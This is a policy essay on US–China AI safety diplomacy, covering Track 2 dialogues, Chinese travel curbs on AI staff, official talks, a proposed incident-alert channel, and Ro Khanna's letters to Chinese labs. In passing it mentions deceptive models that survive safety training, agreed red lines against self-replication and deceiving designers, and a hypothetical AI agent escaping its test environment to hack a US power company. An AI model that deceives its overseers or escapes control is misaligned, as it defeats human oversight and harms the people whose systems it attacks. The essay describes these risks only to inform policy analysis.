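Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, was more guarded in 2025. She thought the experts had built trust among themselves, but tension between the two countries had limited their progress. Her view is reasonable given the public record. The dialogue has produced a shared vocabulary and a group of people who can call one another, but its effect on policy remains hard to separate from what the governments would have done anyway.

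### What follows an executive into the room

If executives are silent because they are constrained, a confidential meeting would help most if they fear publicity and hardly at all if they fear their own government. Reports of travel limits since early 2025 suggest that the government is a large part of the constraint, at least on contact with foreigners.

| Date | Reported restriction |
|---|---|
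| Early 2025 | Authorities advise leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, and ask those who travel to report before and after |
| May 2026 | Some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need approval to travel abroad |
| September 2026 | New exit rules take effect nationally, and some families of restricted staff also need approval |

The earliest of these reports, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), matters most for candour. It relayed a Wall Street Journal account that travellers had to brief the authorities on what they did and whom they met. The Journal also reported that Liang Wenfeng declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris, and that another founder cancelled a trip to the United States on instructions from Beijing. Executives who expect to account for a conversation when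 they get home are in effect speaking to officials, even if none are present.

China then tightened its travel rules. Some AI engineers at private companies had previously only needed to report foreign trips, according to heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by May 2026 people doing strategically important work needed permission. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that the limits cover founders, researchers and executives, though nobody outside knows whether seniority or role determines who is on the list.

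The national rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who thinks officials can define such offences vaguely. Two weeks later the Taiwanese site Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, reported that some spouses and children of AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. These restrictions are not blanket bans, and it is unclear how many families they cover. But they give founders whose families need permission to travel another reason to avoid displeasing officials.

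The limits are reportedly meant to protect technology and know-how. In 2025, the authorities also feared that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request. None of the reports mentions a ban on discussing catastrophic risk. They support the narrower version of the constraint reading, in which executives may be able to speak at home but not to foreigners. That would be a problem for Track 2 dialogues, because the people they bring are foreigners.

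We can use illustrative numbers to calculate how this changes the value of a private conversation. We again start with a 50% chance that an executive is worried.

| Setting | Worried executives who voice concern | Unworried executives who voice concern | Chance of worry if concern is voiced | Chance of worry if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Keeping to approved lines | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

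If an executive speaking freely expressed concern about catastrophic risk, that would nearly settle whether they are worried. The same concern is weak evidence if the executive is keeping to approved lines, because anyone can repeat the official warnings about loss of control.

A more basic problem is that the executives seldom attend. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that most participants in recent AI dialogues were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. A retired diplomat's private opinion, even if sincere, is almost no evidence of what Liang or Eddie Wu thinks. The need for approval also skews the sample, since an executive who gets permission to attend probably gets it partly because the authorities trust him to say nothing surprising.

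Foreigners can avoid the travel problem by going to China. American experts who spoke at forums in Shanghai and Beijing in 2026 had some of their best conversations in side meetings with researchers, officials and industry representatives, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. A conversation over a meal is harder to monitor than a delegation's statement, though the Chinese guests may still have to report it. Several such conversations with engineers who know what their companies test would probably reveal more than one appearance by a chief executive.

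### Evidence for people who are not worried

If the executives are unconcerned, a private meeting is useful for giving them, or people they listen to, reasons to change their minds, since they have no hidden opinion to reveal. Published research is a good place to start because discussing it doesn't require anyone to disclose secrets. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gives the example of experiments in which deceptive language models stayed deceptive after standard safety training. A Chinese laboratory could try to repeat such a result on its own models instead of relying on an American company's report.

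Unofficial dialogues would help more with executives who don't believe in the danger than with those who put other problems first, because the dialogues can't give the second group a commercial or political reason to act.

The value of a dialogue also depends on its subject. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) judges that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain traction in China, and that joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. Starting with misuse could build working relationships, and much of the testing would also be useful for studying loss of control. But the two sides could discuss misuse for years without reaching loss of control, on which they may disagree.

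The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone straight to that question. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes leading scientists from China and the West, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts five meetings since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross:

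- copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help
- seeking power or influence without authorisation
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own
- consistently deceiving their designers or regulators about their abilities or tendencies

At a later meeting in Venice, signatories called for agreements on emergency preparedness and for research into verification. In July 2025, they discussed deception by AI systems at a meeting in Shanghai attended by the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

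These statements are the clearest evidence that prominent Chinese experts will sign warnings about loss of control alongside foreigners. However, the signatories are mostly scientists. Guest and Williams note that the Beijing statement had some corporate signatories, but they know of fewer warnings from leaders of Chinese AI companies than from leaders of American ones. The red lines also have not bound companies in either country. Zhipu's planned "fully self-training" model and the American laboratories' own use of AI to build its successors could cross the first line, depending on how much human approval and help remains. The statement leaves others to define how much is enough.

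### Warning signs for people who think "not yet"

The practical case for dialogue is strongest under the "not yet" explanation. If Chinese developers can't yet perceive some risks, as Eric Xu suggested, they could learn about them from American laboratories before their own models produce them. An American company could explain which early behaviour preceded a serious incident, which tests missed it, and what stopped it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be a good first example, since much about it is already public.

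Delegates could also ask executives what a model would have to do before they changed their plans, a question public interviews rarely pursue. Executives who sincerely think "not yet" should be able to name something, such as a model copying itself outside a test environment or defeating an attempt to shut it down. An answer written down in advance, even one a researcher gave on their behalf, would help distinguish them from executives who just have other priorities.

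The most useful warnings come from unreleased models, which makes them risky to share. Guest and Williams worry about two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, in which a participant passes on knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful systems. Some safety techniques have this effect because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a more useful product or weapon. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a participant reveals how powerful a country's systems are. Even saying that a company has begun testing for a particular danger could suggest that its models are close to posing it.

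They therefore recommend topics that experts can discuss without non-public technical detail:

| Topic | Reason it is fairly safe |
|---|---|
| How companies organise risk assessments and outside audits | Delegates can compare procedures without describing a model |
| Lessons from national regulation | Most of the material is public |
| International institutions and red lines | The discussion needs no secret capabilities data |
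| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | Success would reduce proliferation overall |
| Ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe | Published research supplies enough examples |
| Selected safety methods, such as spotting anomalous behaviour | They add relatively little to a model's power |

The list excludes more than it first appears to. Delegates can discuss how to run an audit, but they can't always discuss what the last one found. They can agree that a model shouldn't hide its abilities, but an American delegate may be unable to describe a model that has done so. Guest and Williams accept that secret information would make some discussions more productive, and they leave governments to decide how much risk that benefit justifies.

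It is uncertain whether disclosure also makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* found that it does, but Guest and Williams cite a later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager in which disclosure increases the danger only when a small lead in performance greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. National security is therefore a stronger reason for caution than race dynamics.

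For incidents, a sensible compromise is to agree on the form of a warning before anyone needs to send one. Experts could settle which events deserve a report, what it should contain, and which technical details a company may withhold. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a standing official channel for this purpose and stress building it before a crisis. An unofficial group could test the format on past accidents first.

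### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

Unofficial talks probably did help to change a government's mind during the Cold War. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear weapons. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against defences that shoot down incoming missiles. They reasoned that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it, so both would spend a great deal and end up no safer.

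Most of the Soviet scientists disagreed, since a weapon that only destroyed other weapons seemed plainly good to them. The Americans kept making the argument, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it in June 1967, when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put it to him in person. A year later the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss limits. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

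The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that these contacts helped change the Soviet position. In his account, Soviet scientists learned the argument from the Americans, accepted it and took it to leaders who trusted their technical advice. The rival explanation is that Soviet leaders followed their interests. Their system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, and a treaty could restrain the defence that the United States had announced. Both accounts can be partly right. The expense and the American plans gave Moscow a reason to reconsider, while the scientists provided a theory of why mutual limits would make it safer.

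The Pugwash case supports using dialogue to persuade people much more than using it to discover hidden worry. The Soviet authorities decided who could attend. For the talks to work, delegates had to listen and have access to leaders at home, but they did not have to confess private doubts.

The meetings could miss people like Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In July 1967 he secretly wrote to the Party leadership, urging it to accept an American proposal to limit missile defences. The leadership refused his request to publish an article making the case. He was the kind of worried, constrained insider whom foreigners might hope to hear from in a private dialogue, but he was not among the scientists the state sent abroad, so even foreigners who attended every Pugwash conference would not have learned his opinion.

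If Chinese AI follows the same pattern, people like Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, whose government connections the Carnegie Endowment describes, will be more useful delegates than the heads of AI companies. The pace is less encouraging, because four years passed between Udaipur and the Soviet offer to talk, and another four before the treaty, while Amodei's September warning covered only the next 6 to 12 months. The treaty also dealt with large radars and launch sites that satellites could see, whereas an AI training run is easier to hide.

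### Objections to talking

Some critics think Chinese delegates present authorised messages as private opinions. China Focus treats this as a practical problem for Western researchers, who can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a position the state has directed. Chinese participants could have the same suspicion about the American delegates in Thailand, who had just come from the Pentagon.

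An authorised message is poor evidence of what an executive privately thinks, but it can be good evidence of what the Party-state is willing to consider. That may be more useful to know, since the Party-state would probably decide whether China slows AI development. Governments sometimes use unofficial talks to test ideas they could later disown. It would be a mistake to count the same statement as both an official signal and proof of private concern.

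Fear of leaks has ended scientific exchanges before. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began working together on arms control and the security of nuclear materials in the mid-1990s, but the programme collapsed amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American weapon designs. Delegates to AI talks expect some spying. One American in the Thailand series assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because a report to Chinese intelligence would spread their message faster. That attitude is fine for arguments about safety but not for model designs. Guest and Williams' list covers what is on the agenda, but not the risk that a traveller's laptop or phone becomes a target. By keeping technical secrets out of meetings, their restrictions might also make it easier for Chinese experts to attend, since Beijing limits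 travel because it fears leaks too.

The complaint that talk replaces action is harder to answer. China Focus, which favours the dialogues, admits that the people who attend them work largely separately from those who brief Congress on AI strategy. It identifies no mechanism that feeds the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary into the American government's technical standards. The talks can survive a diplomatic freeze because they are independent of government, but that independence also makes them easy to ignore.

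Still, bringing a few dozen experts together once or twice a year costs very little, so even a small chance of preventing a misunderstanding could justify it. The meetings are harder to justify if governments make concessions to secure them, a common complaint in Washington according to Guest and Williams, or postpone safety rules while the experts confer. The United States would be foolish to relax chip controls in return for another round of Track 2 talks, since private experts can't promise anything on China's behalf.

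## What talks between the two governments can settle

People who think political constraints keep Chinese executives silent usually put official talks ahead of unofficial ones, because only the Party-state can make it safe for executives to speak or order their companies to hold back. A text that Xi endorsed would also give executives something to quote at home without seeming to echo foreigners.

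Official talks would still be useful if executives are unconcerned. Governments often regulate dangers that companies see no reason to spend money on, and Chinese regulators were already planning for loss of control in 2024, when most executives said nothing about it. Companies that thought a limit pointless would probably do the minimum to comply, so enforcement would matter more. If executives think it is too early to worry, the two governments could agree now on what to do when models reach a threshold that still seems distant.

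### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A common account, that America sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls, is right about China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with support from technology and planning agencies, and that the delegation protested about restrictions on AI chips.

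Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, but sources disagree about their expertise. Geopolitechs describes them as specialists in AI safety and critical technologies, while Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls them generalists from institutions that could not evaluate frontier models. They were probably experts in technology policy rather than in testing models. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The meeting produced no joint statement or project.

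The only concrete understanding to follow was Biden and Xi's pledge in Lima that November to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump took office, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he wanted some. Bessent gave the talks a narrower purpose, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The talks took about four months to begin, though he had thought they could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts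 are cautiously optimistic*.

Bessent also doubted there would be talks if China were ahead, and said America would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the result and then roll it out to the world (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against something close to this the same week. She favoured exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules America had defined alone.

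On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc reports that Bessent kept chip controls out of the proposal (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later at the White House, Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026).

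By 26 September both governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The discrepancy is harmless in itself, but it shows that an American summary is a poor guide to what China accepted.

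This matters more for the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

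China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's account is so far one participant's description of a conversation. If Beijing confirmed it, the agreement would extend the Lima pledge well beyond nuclear weapons. Even this broader agreement would govern how armed forces use AI, and would do nothing about a company losing control of a model in training.

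Whether the new dialogue has met depends on whether the New York trade talks or the Shenzhen summit count as meetings. China's commerce ministry said that the New York talks included a "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The September announcements promised another exchange in November. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But by 17 November the governments had set no separate date for the exchange (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), and there seems to have been no public report of officials holding one since. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

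### What former negotiators think is feasible

Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled two small groups for ChinaTalk about what an official dialogue on AI safety could achieve. Seven respondents were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on unofficial AI safety dialogues. Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, and on value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

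Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the governments already had an agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The participants in unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

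Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three of the four concern misuse by third parties. Kimmel thinks the two governments' interests generally align on such misuse and that experts can discuss the threat in technical terms. None of the four is about an AI system escaping its developers' control.

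The poll is a useful guide to what experienced Americans expect, but the sample is too small for fine distinctions. If one of the seven former officials changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the respondents through professional connections and referrals, and nobody in the first group had negotiated for China. The groups may also differ in optimism partly because people who join unofficial dialogues presumably believe in talking, whereas some of the former officials had watched years of talks fail.

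Earlier channels between the two governments have failed when tensions rose. China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues, as well as climate talks, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China could also suspend an AI channel or leave it unanswered. The current talks are especially exposed to trade disputes because China treats them as part of the trade consultations. But Bessent and He deal with each other regularly and have access to their leaders, unlike the officials who met in Geneva.

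### Expertise and authority in different offices

Asia Society argues that even if the politics go well, neither government has an institution that could carry out an ambitious agreement. Such an institution would need to be able to test models and coordinate diplomacy, and it would need authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and access to the country's leaders. In both countries, power usually lies with people who can't judge the tests rather than with those who know most about testing, a problem Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

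The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has voluntary agreements to evaluate the leading companies' models, but it can't stop a release. The National Security Agency has more authority and great expertise in cyberattacks, but including an intelligence agency in a first round of talks with China would be awkward. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has been running classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary process, focused mainly on cyberattacks, in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Bessent leads the talks with China, but his department has little experience with AI.

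China has a similar problem. The foreign ministry can negotiate principles but can't direct the regulators, economic planners, security services or armed forces. The closest thing to an American-style testing institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. Several members test models, but the association itself doesn't. If America sent CAISI to a technical meeting, it is unclear which Chinese body would be its counterpart.

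Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years, probably with separate channels for technical evaluation and political oversight. That seems right for a common testing standard or an agreed definition of a dangerous capability. But the gap between the two governments matters less for simple communication. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, without first reorganising how either government handled nuclear weapons.

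### A notice about an escaped agent

An incident channel is the most practical thing the governments have agreed on, but they have not said publicly who would staff it, what it would be used for or what should follow an alert. To see what they would need to settle, suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company escapes its test environment and starts breaking into computers at an American electricity company. American defenders would see an intrusion from China into the power grid, and they would probably suspect the Chinese government because they have caught its hackers in American infrastructure before.

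American and Chinese experts who want safeguards against such confusion say that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A useful notice would therefore have to be short:

| Item | What China's notice would say |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent has left a test environment and is entering American computers |
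| Responsibility | A company was testing it, and no government body ordered the intrusion |
| Time and place | When it escaped, which network addresses it is using and which targets it has reached |
| Status | Whether the company can still stop it, and what it has tried |
| Request | Block these addresses, keep the logs and hold off retaliation while both sides check |
| Next contact | A duty officer's details and the time of the next message |

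The notice could leave out the model's design, its parameters and its scores on other tests. It would reveal that the company has an agent capable of escaping, but the electricity company would soon have discovered that anyway. A convention that governments drew up after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 is a good precedent for the format. It requires a country to report the time, place, nature and likely cause of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders, and both China and the United States are parties to it.

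The company would first have to tell its government. In China, the national computer emergency response team, which helped write the official framework on AI risks, could check the technical details. A 24-hour office would then send the notice to its American counterpart. The office would need standing authority to do so, because a notice that required approval from several ministries would arrive too late.

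The usual model for such offices is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which America and the Soviet Union agreed to establish in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses them as a precedent with its own limits. The centres have exchanged thousands of routine notices about matters such as missile launches, so their staff don't have to learn how the link works during an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. Monthly test messages would be an easy way to start, and would show early if one side had stopped answering.

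The two governments can agree to notify each other of AI accidents without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose China has an accident that America could mistake for an attack, and that a notice would cut the chance of mistaken retaliation from 20% to 5%. These numbers are only illustrative. If retaliation would do China 100 units of harm, the notice reduces the expected harm by 15 units. China should send it as long as the embarrassment and the disclosed information would do less harm than that. The calculation doesn't use the probability of human extinction from AI, so someone who thinks extinction is impossible can reach the same answer as Dario Amodei, who takes the risk seriously.

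The two governments would still need to agree on what to report. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche points out that the countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and how to respond to one. The simplest criterion would be based on effects. A government would send a notice whenever an AI system under its jurisdiction had entered computers in the other country without permission and might do serious damage. Neither side would have to decide whether the system was "superintelligent" or had goals of its own.

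By the same numbers, China would probably not report incidents that America is unlikely to trace. If America had only a one-in-four chance of tracing the intrusion to China, keeping quiet would carry a 5% risk of retaliation, the same as sending a notice, so reporting would not reduce China's risk. China would have even less reason to report a model that tried to escape but never left the company's own computers. Yet these near misses may be the best early warnings of loss of control. An incident channel is therefore better at preventing an accidental war than at helping the two countries learn how AI systems escape human control.

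The reasons for executives' silence also matter for these talks, because a government can't pass on a warning that its companies never give it. An executive who is worried but feels unable to say so publicly might delay reporting an incident for fear of punishment, while one who isn't worried might not recognise a strange test result as an incident. Either government could reduce delays caused by fear by promising leniency to companies that report promptly. American aviation regulators similarly waive penalties for many unintentional violations when pilots report them within ten days.

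A government could also abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. The notice in the table offers some protection because the recipient's defenders can check parts of it. If China said it had shut the agent down at 03:00 and the same intrusion continued for hours afterwards, America would have reason to doubt the rest of the message.

### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, America would loosen its export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. This appeals because Beijing has wanted relief from the controls since at least the Geneva meeting, and America can offer little else that China wants as much. Salib and Goldstein have proposed a similar deal.

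If America traded advanced chips for safety commitments, it couldn't take the chips back once they were in Chinese data centres, but China could abandon its commitments a year later. The chips would also shrink the lead that lets America slow AI development a little on its own. Offering access to rented computing power in data centres outside China would be safer, because America could have it cut off if China broke its word, although Chinese companies would keep any models they had already trained.

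Washington does not seem interested in either version. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents overseas. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. If he is right, offering more H200s would gain Washington very little. Kimmel thinks export controls should stay in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. That makes sense for an incident channel, which serves both countries without any concessions in return. A mutual slowdown would be harder to separate from chips, since computing power largely determines who gains from it.

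### Beijing's gains from diplomacy

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Beijing benefits from AI diplomacy even when it achieves little. Countries are still deciding what rules AI should follow. If they adopt Chinese standards, which also reflect the Party's political preferences, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. China also wins goodwill in developing countries by presenting itself as a generous partner.

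This is a stronger objection to leaving global rule-making to China than to holding talks with it. Wong and Fedasiuk want America to take an active part in international forums so that Beijing doesn't set the rules unopposed. Their concern applies more to a broad joint declaration, especially one with many words like "safe" and "controllable" that each government can interpret as it likes, than to a private incident line, which sets no standards for anyone's exports. America also wants to set the rules, as Bessent's remark about spreading American values shows.

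Kimmel reports a related worry among hawks that China will use long negotiations to delay American action. A good test is whether Washington holds back from something it would otherwise have done, and the new chip restrictions suggest that it has not yet. The risk would grow if American officials began postponing domestic safety rules or export controls to protect the next summit.

### Promises that nobody can check

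In 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on the hackers' intent and neither side trusted the other to judge that intent. The security company FireEye found fewer intrusions by Chinese groups in the following months, but the decline had begun about a year before the pledge.

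The military understanding that Bessent described could be even harder to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether an officer weighs a computer's recommendation or approves it in two seconds. A software update could also remove a requirement for human approval. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines instead. Those details would at least clarify what counts as a violation, even if neither side could detect one.

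Some promises need less checking than others. A government has its own reasons to keep an unreliable machine from starting a nuclear war and to explain an accident that the other side is about to discover. It would probably do both without inspectors, but because these promises serve its own interests, they are little evidence that it would accept sacrifices. A promise to slow AI development needs more checking because each side might gain by secretly breaking it. Checks that could make a slowdown worth the risk would have to reach into data centres and companies, and neither government's public description of the new dialogue mentions such checks.

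## What persuading Chinese companies could achieve

Outsiders who don't want to wait for the two governments could try to persuade Chinese AI companies directly. How much this could achieve depends on what the companies are free to decide. In the autumn of 2026, several took new safety measures, but none announced a slowdown.

### What a company can decide for itself

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists what the leading companies did within a few weeks. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, describing the model's abilities and risks. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing the weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model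 closed.

Such openness had been rare. According to an analysis Thorbecke cites, developers published a safety report for only about 31 of 857 model releases (3.6%) from 2021 to mid-September 2026.

| Decision | Who decides in practice | Evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities and hire safety staff | The company | DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation that it could not veto |
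| Publish the results | Mostly the company | Tencent did, though bad results may alarm regulators and investors |
| Weaken a dangerous ability | The company | Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Release or withhold a model's weights | The company, for now | Alibaba withheld some, but regulators have considered limits on access from abroad |
| Endorse a foreign call to slow down | The Party-state | Beijing has publicly rejected Amodei's plan |
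| Admit foreign inspectors | The Party-state | Officials fear leaks, and secrecy and data laws are broad |
| Ignore national adoption targets | The Party-state | The State Council set them, and local officials have to meet them |

The entry on weights is the most disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the release of open-weight models a "deliberate PRC strategy" to make other countries dependent on China, backed by state policy and capital. If so, a company that keeps its weights private is working against the state. But Alibaba and Zhipu have both held weights back, at least for a time, so any such strategy leaves companies some discretion. That discretion might not extend to every leading Chinese company closing its best models at once.

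Companies have much less freedom to endorse a slowdown led from abroad. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that China sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A company that joined such a pause would be negotiating over a capability that the state considers its own.

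A company could still slow down without endorsing anything, by testing a model for two more months before releasing it. But competition from domestic rivals would limit the effect on Chinese AI as a whole. If Moonshot were 30 days ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and delayed a model by 60 days, the competitor would reach the same level first, and Chinese AI would be delayed by only 30 days. Persuading one company can therefore make its models safer, but it does much less to slow China down.

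### Ro Khanna's letters

In September 2026 Ro Khanna began his approach to Chinese companies by asking DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot for a commitment they were in no position to make. He wanted them to join American laboratories in agreeing to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing the development of more advanced systems until safeguards could catch up. The phrase came from a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of American AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Khanna's deadline was 22 September, eight days after China's Foreign Ministry attacked Amodei's plan. IANS reports that none of the three companies responded in time.

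Khanna wrote again to Liang Wenfeng, Eddie Wu and Yang Zhilin in a letter that Targeted News Service dates to 28 September. This time he mainly wanted information about self-improving AI, superintelligence, kill switches, testing and verification. He asked when the companies expect AGI or superintelligence, whether they test models on computers cut off from outside networks, and whether they check models for dangerous biological capabilities. He also asked whether they would work with American experts on ways to verify a treaty, and whether they would allow independent inspections.

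A non-governmental agency would carry out the inspections if the two countries concluded a treaty, according to *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor* (Barbu, 2026). Khanna acknowledged in the letter that the companies were unlikely to answer in full.

He also gave them reasons not to, accusing them in the same letter of involvement in human rights abuses and censorship, of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and of illicitly distilling American models. In a separate letter, he urged American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor Chinese frontier laboratories. An executive in Hangzhou could reasonably suspect that anything he told Khanna would help those agencies.

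Khanna was asking for restraint from the United States as well as China. He planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban self-improving AI in the United States until federal safeguards existed, with criminal penalties (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). But he wants America to stay ahead. In December he told a hearing that losing the AI race to China would be "an economic and national security nightmare", according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). By then he was appealing to Xi Jinping and urging Beijing to regulate Chinese open-weight models. None of the companies seems to have replied publicly to either request.

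### What the missing replies show

All three explanations for executives' silence predict that they would ignore Khanna. A worried executive under political constraint would be afraid to answer, and an unconcerned one would see no reason to. An executive who thinks "not yet" might have something to say about future thresholds, but would probably not say it to a hostile foreign legislator.

The companies also had legal reasons to keep quiet. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that the US Commerce Department was investigating Moonshot over its use of American chips, and that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of industrial-scale distillation. In June the US Department of War had listed Alibaba as a Chinese military company. Almost any lawyer would advise a company in that position not to send Congress a written account of its models and plans.

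A reply would also have been poorly received in China. Two House committees asked the American delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese models. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the request politically driven. A Chinese company that cooperated with a similar request would risk the same criticism and worse consequences.

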